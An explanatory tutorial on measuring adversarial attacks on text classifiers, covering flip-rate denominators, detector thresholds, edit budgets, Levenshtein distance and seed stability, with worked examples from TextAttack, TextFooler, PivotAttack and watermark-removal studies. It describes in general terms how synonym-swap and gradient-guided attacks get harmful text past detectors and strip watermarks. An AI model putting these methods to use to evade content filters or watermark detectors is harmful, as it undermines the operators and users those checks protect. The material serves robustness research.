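# Measuring adversarial text attacks: flip rate, edit budget, BLEU and stability across seeds

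## What a text attack is and what one run records

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a review. A text evasion attack slightly rewrites an input so that the classifier returns a different label, although a human reader would still give the text its original label. *TCAB* (2022), which introduced a large benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, traces these attacks back to spammers evading filters nearly twenty years earlier, and adds that general-purpose attacks are now available in ready-made software packages.

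Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model. It computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score as its decision. A flip is a change in that decision caused by editing the text. In the older literature, the victim is usually a network trained for a single task, such as an LSTM (a design that processes words in sequence) or a fine-tuned copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Large language models are now used as victims too. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 as "zero-shot" classifiers, without any training on the task, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B again after fine-tuning. If the evaluator samples a language model's answers at random, the same unedited text can get two different labels.

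### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how each change to the input would raise or lower a score. With soft-label access, the attacker submits texts and gets back only the scores. If an edit lowers the correct label's score from 0.99 to 0.80, the attacker can keep it and try further edits. With hard-label access, the attacker gets back only the label, and so can't tell whether an edit that leaves the label unchanged came close to changing it or had no effect on the score.

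An attacker who lacks access to one model can prepare the attack on another. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2's gradients to prepare edited texts, then sent up to 1,000 of them per input to a BERT classifier that returned only labels. For AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, they report 107 queries to BERT, the victim model. This count excludes the preparation on GPT-2, which took another 100 optimisation steps per input, with ten samples in each step.

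### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes every attack as a combination of four parts, which the open-source library of the same name implements as interchangeable modules. The goal function checks whether a candidate text achieves the attacker's goal and scores how close it comes. The goal is usually to get any wrong label (an untargeted attack), but sometimes a particular one (a targeted attack). The transformation turns a text into a list of variants, for instance every version with one word replaced by a near-synonym. The constraints are yes-or-no tests that discard unacceptable variants. The search method chooses which remaining variants to try on the victim model and which to edit further. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, adopts the same scheme and treats each attack as a constrained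 search.

In the TextAttack paper's opening example, a BERT sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with 99% confidence. An attack called TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the classifier then labelled the phrase negative, with 100% confidence.

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn, records how far the score of the correct label moves, and ranks the words by that movement. Then, for each word in ranked order, the transformation fetches the nearest neighbours from a table of word vectors, built so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. The constraints remove neighbours that are too distant, belong to another part of speech, or change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, as measured by a second set of vectors. The search keeps the remaining replacement that lowers the correct label's score most. It stops when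 the decision flips or the words run out.

Separating the parts matters for measurement because published attacks tend to change several at once. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because a higher success rate could come from a better search, a better transformation or simply looser constraints.

Four attacks from 2017 to 2020 recur in studies of how to measure text attacks. They are old now (Liang and colleagues compare their own attack with seven others, all from 2021 or later), but much of what researchers know about measuring attacks comes from running these four.

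- HotFlip (2017) uses gradients to choose the swap that most increases the victim model's error, and carries several candidate texts forward at once, a procedure called beam search.
- The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues (2018) keeps a population of edited texts and repeatedly mutates and recombines the most successful ones.
- TextFooler (2019) replaces words with near-synonyms in order of importance, as above.
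- The particle swarm search of Zang and colleagues (2020) also keeps a population, and pulls each member toward the best texts found so far.

### Why "small" needs a definition

In adversarial examples for images, someone can alter the pixels so little that no person sees a difference, and the classifier's label still changes. This isn't possible with text because, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. Anyone can tell "spotless" from "perfect", and even a one-letter edit is visible. In one of their examples, the classifier's decision changes when "film" becomes "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

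For images, researchers pick a numerical distance between the original and the altered picture and call the change imperceptible when the distance is below a threshold. The obvious distance for text is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day", which Morris and colleagues give as an example of an edit that breaks the meaning of a line of Shakespeare, takes four character substitutions. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" roughly keeps the meaning but takes seven edits, or six if the evaluator first converts everything to lower case. Counting in words is no better, since both edits then have a distance of 1, and so does inserting the word "not", as Guo and colleagues observe.

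Someone has to choose what counts as a "small" change, and the right choice depends on the attacker's goal. Morris and colleagues sort the options into four kinds of constraint: on meaning, on grammar, on overlap with the original, and on whether a reader would suspect tampering. Levenshtein distance is an overlap constraint, as is BLEU, a machine translation score for shared word sequences. A student trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone sharing an illegal PDF may not care about suspicion, because the readers know the file has been altered and want it anyway.

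### Three ways to apply a constraint

Suppose the evaluator has chosen a distance $\rho(x, x')$ between the original text $x$ and the edited text $x'$, and an edit budget $\epsilon$, the largest distance allowed. The evaluator can apply the budget at three different points in the attack, and the choice changes what the flip rate measures.

The commonest arrangement is a hard limit during the search. If $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the victim model gets closer to a wrong decision, the attacker solves

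$$\min_{x'} \ \ell(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x, x') \le \epsilon .$$

In TextAttack, the constraints remove every variant over the limit before the search can use it, so every flip in the results is within the budget. Some constraints can be set to compare a variant with either the original text or the version from the previous step. This setting is worth checking, because when each variant is compared only with the previous step, a series of small steps may add up to a large change.

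The evaluator can also let the attack run and filter the finished texts. This is easy with any attack, including one whose code the evaluator cannot modify. But an attack that stops at its first flip returns only one text per input. If the filter rejects that text, the input counts as a failure, even though a different edit might have flipped the decision within the budget. With the same threshold, a filter can therefore give a lower flip rate than a hard limit.

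The third way is to put the distance into the objective as a penalty, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{x'} \ \ell(x') + \lambda \, \rho(x, x') .$$

The attack of Guo and colleagues is the standard example. It uses smooth penalties because gradients cannot pass through a yes-or-no test. Its objective has three terms. A margin loss measures how far the correct label's score is ahead of the highest-scoring wrong label's, and reaches zero once the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. A fluency term measures how improbable the edited text is under a language model. A similarity term compares the original and edited texts using the vectors that a language model computes for their words.

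A penalty discourages large edits but does not cap them. Guo and colleagues chose the weight on the similarity term from a range of 20 to 200. At a weight of 20, an edit that increases the distance by 0.1 adds 2 to the objective, so it is still an improvement if it lowers the margin loss by 3. At a weight of 200, the same edit adds 20 and makes the objective worse. With both penalties switched on, their attack turned a news item about the European Union's accession talks with Turkey into one about accession talks with Barcelona, and the decision changed from "World" to "Business". They mention that unnatural texts could be filtered out by hand at the end, but they did not do this. They report average similarity for each dataset, which does not show how many individual texts ended up far from the original. Comparing such an attack with one under a hard limit therefore requires measuring the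 distance of every edited text afterwards.

### Search space, query budget and seed

The transformation and the constraints together fix the search space: all edited versions of a text that remain open to the attack. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write it as

$$S(x) = \{\, T(x) \mid C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ holds for every constraint } j \,\},$$

where $T(x)$ stands for a transformed text. Its size grows very quickly. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible replacements, every word can stay as it is or take one of $T$ other values, which gives $(T+1)^W - 1$ edited texts once the unedited one is left out. With eight replacements per word, the five-word sentence about the actor has 59,048 versions. The ten-word sentence about the soundtrack has about 3.5 billion. Constraints cut these numbers down, but for texts of ordinary length nobody can try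 everything. When an attack fails, then, there may still be an edit that flips the decision and that the search never reached.

How much of the search space an attack covers depends on its query budget, the number of times it may query the victim model for one text. In attacks on BERT that replaced words in Yelp reviews with near-synonyms, Yoo and colleagues counted an average of 189 queries per successful attack for a search that ranks words by deleting them, as TextFooler does, and 20,279 for particle swarm search. In *TextHoaxer*, Ye, Miao and colleagues objected that earlier hard-label attacks assumed unlimited queries, whereas real applications usually allow few. Liang and colleagues set the limit at 100 for their main comparison, which rules out some methods on long texts. Ranking by deletion takes one query per word, so a 150-word review would use up the budget before the first edit.

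The seed is the number that fixes the random choices. Yoo and colleagues class beam search and greedy searches like TextFooler's as deterministic, and the genetic attack and particle swarm search as random. That classification covers only the search. Some transformations in TextAttack insert or substitute a random character, so a deterministic search can still produce different texts from one run to the next. Training the victim model and sampling an answer from a language model also involve random choices, so "the seed" is ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies what it controlled. TextAttack's *Attacker API Reference* lists a default seed of 765 and no default query budget. Someone who repeats a run without changing the seed should expect the same random choices, and learns nothing about how much the result varies across seeds.

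### The per-text record

A run is one execution of an attack on a whole test set with one seed. Every measure of an attack's strength summarizes the same table, which has one row for each text in each run. A thousand texts and five seeds make 5,000 rows.

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Text and run | An identifier for each | Following one text across runs |
| Original label | The correct label according to the dataset | Spotting texts that the victim model got wrong before any edit |
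| Decision before | The victim model's label for the unedited text | The baseline for a flip |
| Decision after | Its label for the edited text | Showing whether the decision flipped |
| Edited text | The complete text as a reader would see it | Computing any other distance later; showing the text to people |
| Edit distance | A number and its unit (characters, words or a share of either) | Checking the edit budget |
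| Queries used | All consultations of the victim model for this text | Checking the query budget |
| Seed | The number, and what it controlled | Comparing runs |

A run should record the edited text as a raw string. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and some attacks edit the tokens directly. Guo and colleagues describe an edited text that contained the tokens "jui" and "cy". Written out, these form "juicy", which the victim model's software split into "juic" and "y", so the model received a different input from the one the attack had optimised. They found such mismatches rare, with a token error rate of around 2%, and computed their results after splitting the text again. The safe order is to write the text out, submit it afresh, and only then record the decision.

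Failed attacks need rows as well. There are several ways to calculate a flip rate, with different denominators, and none of them works with a table that holds only the successes. Such a table also omits the queries used by failed attacks, which can be numerous because the search runs to its end. The averages that Yoo and colleagues give omit them too, because they are per successful attack. Morris and colleagues report that TextAttack stores the victim model's outputs and looks them up when a search returns to a text it has already tried, and that this alone made the genetic attack five times faster. The evaluator has to decide whether a repeated lookup counts as a query, and state the choice.

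An evaluator can often use the query counts from a single run to find how the attack would have done on a smaller query budget, by counting only the flips that came within that budget. This works if the budget does not affect how the attack proceeds. The attack of Liang and colleagues, however, reserves a fraction of the total budget for one of its stages, and its limit on the share of changed words depends on how many queries remain. Its first 100 queries in a 500-query run therefore differ from those in a run with a budget of 100. For an attack of this type, the evaluator has to run each budget separately and record the budget in another column.

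## How a flip is defined and counted

To calculate a flip rate, the evaluator has to decide which changes count as flips and which texts belong in the denominator. These choices vary between papers, but most papers report the result as "attack success rate".

Suppose a test set has $N$ texts. Text $i$ has the correct label $y_i$, $x_i$ is its unedited form, $x'_i$ is its edited form, and $f$ is the victim model. Three counts cover most of the definitions in use:

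$$C = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

$$F = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ f(x'_i) \neq y_i]$$

$$D = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)]$$

$C$ is the number of texts that the victim model classified correctly before the attack, and $F$ is the number of those it got wrong afterwards. $D$ is the number of texts on which the model's decision changed, including texts it got wrong before the attack.

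In an invented example, a detector sorts 1,000 texts, 500 harmful and 500 harmless. Before the attack, it classifies 900 of them correctly, 450 of each kind. The attack flips the decision on 540 of those 900, 180 from harmful to harmless and 360 from harmless to harmful. It also changes the decision on 30 of the 100 texts that the detector had misclassified.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
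| Flip rate over correctly classified texts | $F / C$ | 540 / 900 = 60% |
| Flip rate over all texts | $F / N$ | 540 / 1,000 = 54% |
| After-attack accuracy | $(C - F) / N$ | 360 / 1,000 = 36% |
| Change from the original prediction | $D / N$ | 570 / 1,000 = 57% |
| Harmful texts passed as harmless | $F_{\text{harmful}} / C_{\text{harmful}}$ | 180 / 450 = 40% |

### Texts that were wrong from the start

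TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports a test of DeepWordBug, an attack that changes a few characters, on an LSTM trained on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. TextAttack skips texts that the model already misclassifies, which here were 43 of 200 reviews. It attacked the other 157 and flipped the LSTM's prediction on 128, a success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. The LSTM still classified the remaining 29 correctly, so its after-attack accuracy is 29/200, or 14.5%.

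The same page reports that the attack changed 15.5% of the words and needed 32.7 queries on average "among the 157 successful attacks". But 157 is the number of attempts, of which 128 succeeded. The wording is probably a slip, but it leaves a little doubt about which texts the averages cover.

Counting every review that the LSTM had wrong at the end would include the 43 it had wrong before the attack as well as the 128 that the attack flipped. The success rate would be 171 out of 200, or 85.5%, but a quarter of those "successes" would be the LSTM's own mistakes. An attack that returned every review unedited would score 21.5%. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine audio, video and text, leaves out inputs that the model already had wrong so that its ordinary errors don't inflate the rate. *SoK* (2024), a paper on how to formalise what attackers know, also criticises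 success rates that reward an attacker for picking a bad model. It proposes a score that uses the result on unedited inputs as the baseline and turns negative when the attack does worse than that.

After-attack accuracy has all $N$ texts in the denominator, but the evaluator normally still attacks only the $C$ texts that the model had right. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) writes this into its definition. With $a = C/N$ for the accuracy before the attack and $r = F/C$ for the flip rate over correctly classified texts,

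$$\text{after-attack accuracy} = a\,(1 - r).$$

Any two of these numbers determine the third. For the LSTM, 78.5% × (1 − 0.815) gives 14.5% again.

For attacks on one victim model and one test set, $C$ and $N$ are fixed, so $F/C$, $F/N$ and after-attack accuracy all rank the attacks in the same order. Across victim models, the rankings can disagree. Suppose a second detector starts at 60% accuracy and loses 45% of its correct texts. It has a lower flip rate than the invented detector, so it looks more robust, but its after-attack accuracy is 33%, against 36%, because it started with lower accuracy.

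Dividing by all texts causes a similar problem. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, divides successful attacks by all images and describes the result as carrying the same information as accuracy under attack. If a success means turning a correct decision into a wrong one, that's true only for a reader who also knows the accuracy before the attack. A rate of 54% over all texts leaves 36% accuracy for a detector that started at 90%, and 26% for one that started at 80%.

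### Any change of decision

The count $D$ doesn't use the correct labels, so it is convenient for unlabelled texts. (The BODEGA benchmark calls the part of its score that records flips the "confusion score".) But $D$ also includes changes that help the victim model. With two labels, any change to a wrong decision makes it right. In the invented data set, the 30 extra changes are all corrections, and they raise the attack figure from 54% to 57%.

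The choice of count matters a great deal when a model is bad at its task. Liang and colleagues define an adversarial example for PivotAttack as a text with $f(X') \neq f(X)$, which is the condition behind $D$. They describe the success rate as the proportion of successfully misclassified examples but don't give the denominator. On Yahoo, a data set of questions sorted into ten topics, Gemma 3 classifies only 19.6% of the questions correctly without training on the task, and Qwen2.5 classifies 23.7% correctly. PivotAttack's success rates against these models on Yahoo are 88.7% and 93.5%.

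Take Gemma 3 and a test set of 1,000 questions, of which it has about 196 right. There are at least three ways to read 88.7%:

- As a share of correctly classified texts, it means that the attack flipped about 174 questions.
- As a share of all texts whose prediction changed, it means 887 changes, and at least 691 of those were on questions that Gemma 3 already had wrong.
- As the share of all texts that are wrong at the end, it includes the 804 that were wrong at the start. The attack then added 83, which is 42% of the questions it could have flipped.

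The published numbers don't show which reading is right. On the five classification data sets, every success rate in the paper is higher than the victim model's error rate before the attack. This must be true under the last reading, but it can also be true under the others, so it's only weak evidence for the last. For BERT on Yelp reviews, $F/C$ and $F/N$ are nearly equal because accuracy before the attack is 96.5%.

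*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on success rates in AI red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), states that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. It gives the analogy of a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise but would not improve the comparison. Likewise, testing 100,000 texts instead of 1,000 would narrow the error bars around $F/C$ and $D/N$, but the two rates would still measure different quantities.

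Flip rates with the same denominator still aren't comparable if the papers define success differently. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, lists the constraints that different papers enforce, such as requiring a flip within a fixed query budget. Two of the attacks it covers, Square and ZO-ADMM, have published success rates of 92.2% and 100% against the same network. The gap doesn't show that ZO-ADMM is stronger until someone confirms that both papers enforced the same constraints. For text, some evaluators count a text as flipped if any of several runs flips it, and some count only valid flips, where people still give the text its original label.

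### Flips toward a particular label

A targeted attack needs a stricter count. For a target label $t$, the targeted flip rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i,\ y_i \neq t,\ f(x'_i) = t]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i,\ y_i \neq t]}.$$

The condition $y_i \neq t$ excludes texts that already have the label the attacker wants. Suppose a news classifier labels 900 articles correctly, 225 of them about business, and the attacker wants every article labelled "Business". If the attack changes the label of 135 of the other 675 articles to "Business", the targeted rate is 20%. If the business articles were included and the attack left them unchanged, they would count as 225 more successes, and the rate would be 40%.

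*Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), a study of stickers that fool image classifiers, defines both a targeted and an untargeted success rate. A targeted rate has to be measured by running a targeted attack. An untargeted attack stops at the first wrong label, so counting how often that label is "Business" underestimates how often an attacker aiming for "Business" could succeed.

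With two labels, a targeted flip is a flip in one direction. For a spam filter or a detector of harmful text, harmful to harmless is usually the direction that matters, since a spammer gains nothing when the filter blocks someone else's legitimate email. In the invented data set, the attack flips 40% of the harmful texts that the detector had caught and 80% of the harmless texts that it had passed. The overall rate of 60% is the average of the two and doesn't describe either direction. A test set with more harmless texts would raise the overall rate, even if the attack and the detector stayed the same.

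The one-direction rate still leaves out the 50 harmful texts that the detector missed before the attack. Adding them to the 180 flips gives 230 out of 500, so 46% of all harmful texts get through after the attack, compared with 10% before it. Someone comparing two attacks on this detector needs the one-direction rate of 40%, but an operator who wants to know how much harmful text reaches users needs the 46%.

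(People who attack in order to get a rival's posts removed want flips in the opposite direction, and for them the relevant figure is the 80%.)

### Decision thresholds

Many detectors don't pick the label with the highest score. They compute one score for "harmful" and flag the text if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. A harmful text then flips when

$$s(x) \geq \tau > s(x').$$

The threshold appears on both sides of this condition, so it affects which texts the detector catches in the first place as well as which of them the attack can flip. Here are four invented harmful texts, with the same edits throughout:

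| Harmful text | Score before | Score after | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.7$ | $\tau = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.75 | holds | holds | flips |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | holds | flips | never caught |
| C | 0.80 | 0.40 | flips | flips | never caught |
| D | 0.60 | 0.30 | flips | never caught | never caught |
| Flip rate | | | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

At a threshold of 0.2 none of the texts would flip. So the same four edits can have a flip rate of 0%, 50%, 67% or 100%. (In a real run the edits would differ as well, because most attacks stop as soon as the decision changes.)

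Lowering the threshold as a defence also makes the detector flag more harmless texts by mistake. The table doesn't show this drawback because it leaves out harmless texts. A flip rate means little without the detector's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts it flags.

Flip rates for two detectors aren't necessarily comparable, even when the detectors use the same threshold. Suppose detector Q computes its score by squaring the score of detector P. Both rank all texts in the same order, so they are equally useful. If an edit lowers a text's score on P from 0.9 to 0.6, its score on Q falls from 0.81 to 0.36. At a threshold of 0.5, the text flips on Q but not on P. Q appears more fragile only because it expresses its scores on a different scale.

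The evaluator can fix this by setting each detector's threshold so that it flags the same share of unedited harmless texts, say 1%. P and Q then flag the same texts, and the same edits give the same flip rate on both. Detectors that do differ are then compared at thresholds where they wrongly flag the same share of harmless texts. The evaluator should still report how many harmful texts each detector caught before the attack, because that number is the denominator of the flip rate. A small sample makes the threshold unreliable, because with 500 harmless texts, a 1% rate depends on the five with the highest scores.

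Some systems have a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. For these, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* multiplies the success rate by the tampering detector's false-negative rate, the share of altered inputs it misses. If the detector misses half of the successful edits in the invented data set, the success rate falls from 54% of all texts to 27%. The multiplication is only correct if the evaluator measured the false-negative rate on edits that flipped the decision, because failed edits may be easier or harder to spot.

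### Refusals and other missing answers

A language model used as a classifier can fail to return a label. Liang and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 to answer with a single digit, but note that such models may refuse some inputs. They excluded the texts that triggered refusals and don't report how many there were, or whether they also excluded a text when the model refused its edited version.

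If the model refuses the unedited text, there is no decision to flip, so it is reasonable to leave the text out. But if refusals are concentrated among the most offensive texts, the remaining test set will be milder than the full data set.

Refusals after the edit are harder to handle. Suppose that, of the 360 texts in the invented data set that did not flip, 90 got no valid answer. The evaluator has three options:

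- counting them as failed attacks, which leaves the rate at 540/900, or 60%;
- excluding them, which gives 540/810, or 66.7%;
- counting them as flips, since the model no longer returns the correct label, which gives 630/900, or 70%.

Excluding refusals can only raise the flip rate, because each one would otherwise count as a failed attack. It also gives each attack its own denominator, since different edits trigger different refusals. After-attack accuracy also depends on how refusals are counted. Only 270 texts still get the correct label, so accuracy is 27% if a refusal counts as an error.

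How to count a text that comes back without a label depends on what the system does with it. If the system blocks the text, counting a flip would overstate the attack's success. If the system lets it through, the attack has succeeded. An evaluator who doesn't know which happens can report the number of missing labels so that readers can calculate the flip rate either way.

### "Flip rate" in counterfactual explanation

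The term "flip rate" is also common in research on counterfactual explanations, which uses small edits that change a model's prediction to show what the prediction depended on. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a language model to fill in masked parts of a text so that a classifier would predict a chosen "contrast" label. In their experiments, this was the label with the second-highest predicted probability. They define flip rate as the proportion of instances for which an edit results in the contrast label.

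In the terms used above, this is a targeted rate, but it is calculated over all texts, including those the classifier got wrong. One of their examples comes from RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions. The classifier answered that Mark went up in George's plane "twice", because of Mark's joke about having had two trips. Removing the joke changed the answer to "only once", which was correct. This edit would be worthless to an attacker but is useful to a developer, because it shows which sentence caused the error.

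The flip rates are close to 100%: 100% on IMDB film reviews, 99.2% on newsgroup posts, and 91.5% to 94.5% on RACE, depending on the labels used to train the editing model. Rates this high hardly distinguish a good method from a poor one. Without the special training, the editing model still reached 99.5% on IMDB, but its edits amounted to 36.0% of the text's length in words, compared with 17.3% with the training.

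Ross and colleagues explicitly distinguish their edits from adversarial attacks. An adversarial example must leave the true label unchanged, whereas their edits may change it. In one IMDB example, changing "7/10" to "4/10" at the end of a glowing review switched the classifier's prediction to negative. It is debatable whether a review that praises everything and awards 4/10 is still positive, but the edit works as an explanation either way because it shows that the classifier relies on the number.

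*MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two flip rates. In its experiments, a language model edits a text to change its own prediction to a target label, chosen at random from the labels that are neither correct nor currently predicted. The soft label flipping rate counts any change of prediction, so it equals $D/N$. The hard label flipping rate counts only changes to the target label. For Qwen3-8B on English sentences from SIB200, a topic data set with seven labels, the soft rate is 74% and the hard rate is 55.6%, so about a quarter of the flips went to a label other than the target.

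The soft and hard flip rates can rank methods in opposite orders. The *MACRO* paper compares editing a text directly in its own language with editing the English version and translating the result. For Gemma3-4B on Chinese Bible verses with six possible topics, the translated edits have a higher soft rate (89.2% against 52.3%) but a lower hard rate (31.5% against 40.5%). The translated texts also differed drastically from the originals, which the paper attributes to translation artefacts. A text that has changed this much will often get a new label, but not necessarily the intended one.

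There is also a use of edited texts in which the aim is to change the *true* label. Developers add such texts to the training data so that the model learns which words really matter, a technique called counterfactual data augmentation. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, study the label flip rate for this purpose:

$$\text{LFR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \mathbb{1}[y'_i \neq y_i],$$

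where $y_i$ is the true label of the original and $y'_i$ is the label that a judge model gives to the edited text. The judge here stands in for a human reader, and a flip means that the edit changed what the text says. For an evasion attack that would be a failure, even though the formula looks almost the same.

The flip rate depends heavily on the judge. In one paper, Qwen2.5-7B edited AG News items, and people who labelled a sample of 45 found that 80% had a new true label. Seven judge models gave rates 18 to 49 points lower. On film reviews, people found that 62% had flipped, and the judges gave rates 22 to 25 points higher. (The paper describes these differences as judge minus human, but they must be human minus judge, because a rate 49 points above 80% would exceed 100%.) Even the best judge was off by 22.78% on average.

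The formula also reintroduces the problem of texts that the judge mislabeled before any edit. It compares the judge's label for the edited text with the data set's label, rather than with the judge's label for the original. If a judge mislabels 20% of unedited texts, a method that copied every text unchanged would have a 20% flip rate.

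## Flip rate as a function of the edit budget

For a given definition of a flip, the flip rate depends on how much of each text the attack may change. An attack that may replace a fifth of the words will usually flip more texts than one that may replace a twentieth, so a published flip rate is one point on a curve of flip rate against edit budget. To draw the curve, the evaluator first needs a measure of the distance between the original and edited texts for the horizontal axis.

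### Computing the Levenshtein distance

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Two strings can be lined up in many ways, so comparing them position by position can overcount the edits. Comparing "great" with "grate" this way gives three mismatches, but deleting the "e" in the middle and adding one at the end takes only two edits.

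The usual method is dynamic programming, which solves the problem for short beginnings of the two strings and builds up from there. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of string $a$ and the first $j$ characters of string $b$. Then $D(i,0) = i$, $D(0,j) = j$, and

$$D(i,j) = \begin{cases} D(i-1,j-1) & \text{if } a_i = b_j \\ 1 + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

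The three terms in the minimum stand for deleting $a_i$, inserting $b_j$ and substituting one for the other. For "great" (down the side) and "grate" (along the top), the full table is:

| | – | g | r | a | t | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| g | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| t | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

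The cell that compares "gre" with "gra" has the value 1. The last letters differ, so we add 1 to the smallest of the values above (1), to the left (1) and diagonally above (0). The bottom right cell holds the edit distance, 2.

Computing the edit distance between two strings of $m$ and $n$ characters takes a table of about $mn$ cells. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions AG News texts of up to 844 characters. For two texts of that length, the table has roughly 712,000 cells, which a computer can fill almost instantly.

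Levenshtein distance has no operation for swapping two neighbouring letters. The distance between "beautiful" and "beuatiful" is therefore 2, although most people would call the change one typing error. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) counts a swap as one edit, so its "1-character" attacks can have a Levenshtein distance of 2.

Some evaluators convert the edit distance into a similarity between 0 and 1. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced the BODEGA benchmark, divides the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. "Great" and "grate" then score 0.6. The paper's example of replacing "call" with "ca||" scores 0.5 if the word is the whole text, but 0.996 if it is part of a 500-character message.

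### Characters, words and shares of a text

The same recurrence works on words if each word counts as one symbol. The result is the word distance. The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changed, which Liang and colleagues define for PivotAttack as

$$\frac{\text{number of positions } j \text{ where } u_j \neq v_j}{L},$$

where $L$ is the number of words, $u_j$ is the $j$-th word of the original and $v_j$ is the word in the same position of the edited text. This formula suits attacks that only replace words. If an attack adds or removes a word, all later words move by one position and nearly all of them count as changed. Dividing the word distance by $L$ avoids the problem.

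Here are four edits to a nine-word sentence from a film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". The first two come from Pruthi and colleagues, and the other two are invented.

| Edit | Character distance | Word distance | Perturbation rate (by position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "downbeat" to "dwnbeat" | 1 | 1 | 11% |
| "beautiful" to "beuatiful" | 2 | 1 | 11% |
| "beautiful" to "gorgeous" | 8 | 1 | 11% |
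| "beautiful" to "beau tiful" | 1 | 2 | 56% |

A budget of one character allows the first and last edits, and a budget of one word allows the first three. A 10% limit on the perturbation rate allows none of them.

The number of edits a percentage limit allows depends on the length of the text. A 10% word limit allows no edits in a sentence of fewer than 10 words, 2 in a 22-word sentence and 20 in a 200-word review. There are 231 ways to choose 2 words out of 22 and about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose 20 out of 200, not counting the choice of replacements. Liang and colleagues sampled only sentences of more than 10 tokens from SST-2, a collection of film review sentences with an average length of 8 words, because shorter ones did not suit their limit. Their SST-2 flip rates therefore apply only to the longer sentences.

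(A fixed number of words has the opposite problem. Two words are half of a four-word sentence and 1% of a 200-word review.)

Average perturbation rates are also hard to compare between datasets whose texts differ in length. Against BERT, PivotAttack changed an average of 1.0% of the words in Yelp reviews and 5.9% in MR, another set of film review sentences. Yelp reviews average 133 words and MR sentences 18, so the attack changed roughly one word per text on both.

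### The curve and the smallest flipping distance

For each text $i$, let $d_i$ be the smallest distance at which the attack found an edit that flips the decision. If the attack never flips the text, $d_i = \infty$. The budget curve is the share of all $N$ texts with a smallest flipping distance of at most $b$:

$$F(b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[d_i \leq b].$$

If five texts need at least 1, 1, 3, 7 and $\infty$ edits to flip, the flip rate is 40% at a budget of one edit, 60% at three and 80% at seven. It stays at 80% for larger budgets because the fifth text never flips.

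The evaluator still has to choose the denominator. If $N$ counts only the texts that the victim model classified correctly before the attack, $F(b)$ is the flip rate among those texts at budget $b$. $N$ can also count the whole test set, with $d_i = 0$ for texts the model already misclassified. The curve then starts at the model's error rate, and $1 - F(b)$ is the after-attack accuracy at budget $b$.

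Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) plot this kind of curve for attacks on watermark detectors in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* A watermark is a statistical trace that a provider leaves in text from its language model, and a removal attack edits the text until the detector no longer detects it. They ran each attack at five strengths, for instance changing 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the words, and measured the distortion of every edited text. For each text, they took the smallest distortion at which the decision flipped, or infinity if it never did, and plotted the share of all texts at or below each value. They define distortion as 1 minus a similarity score from a language model, so the horizontal axis doesn't show edit distance. $d_i$ is also coarse because they tested only five strengths. If changing 6% of the words would have been enough, the plot shows the distortion at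 10%.

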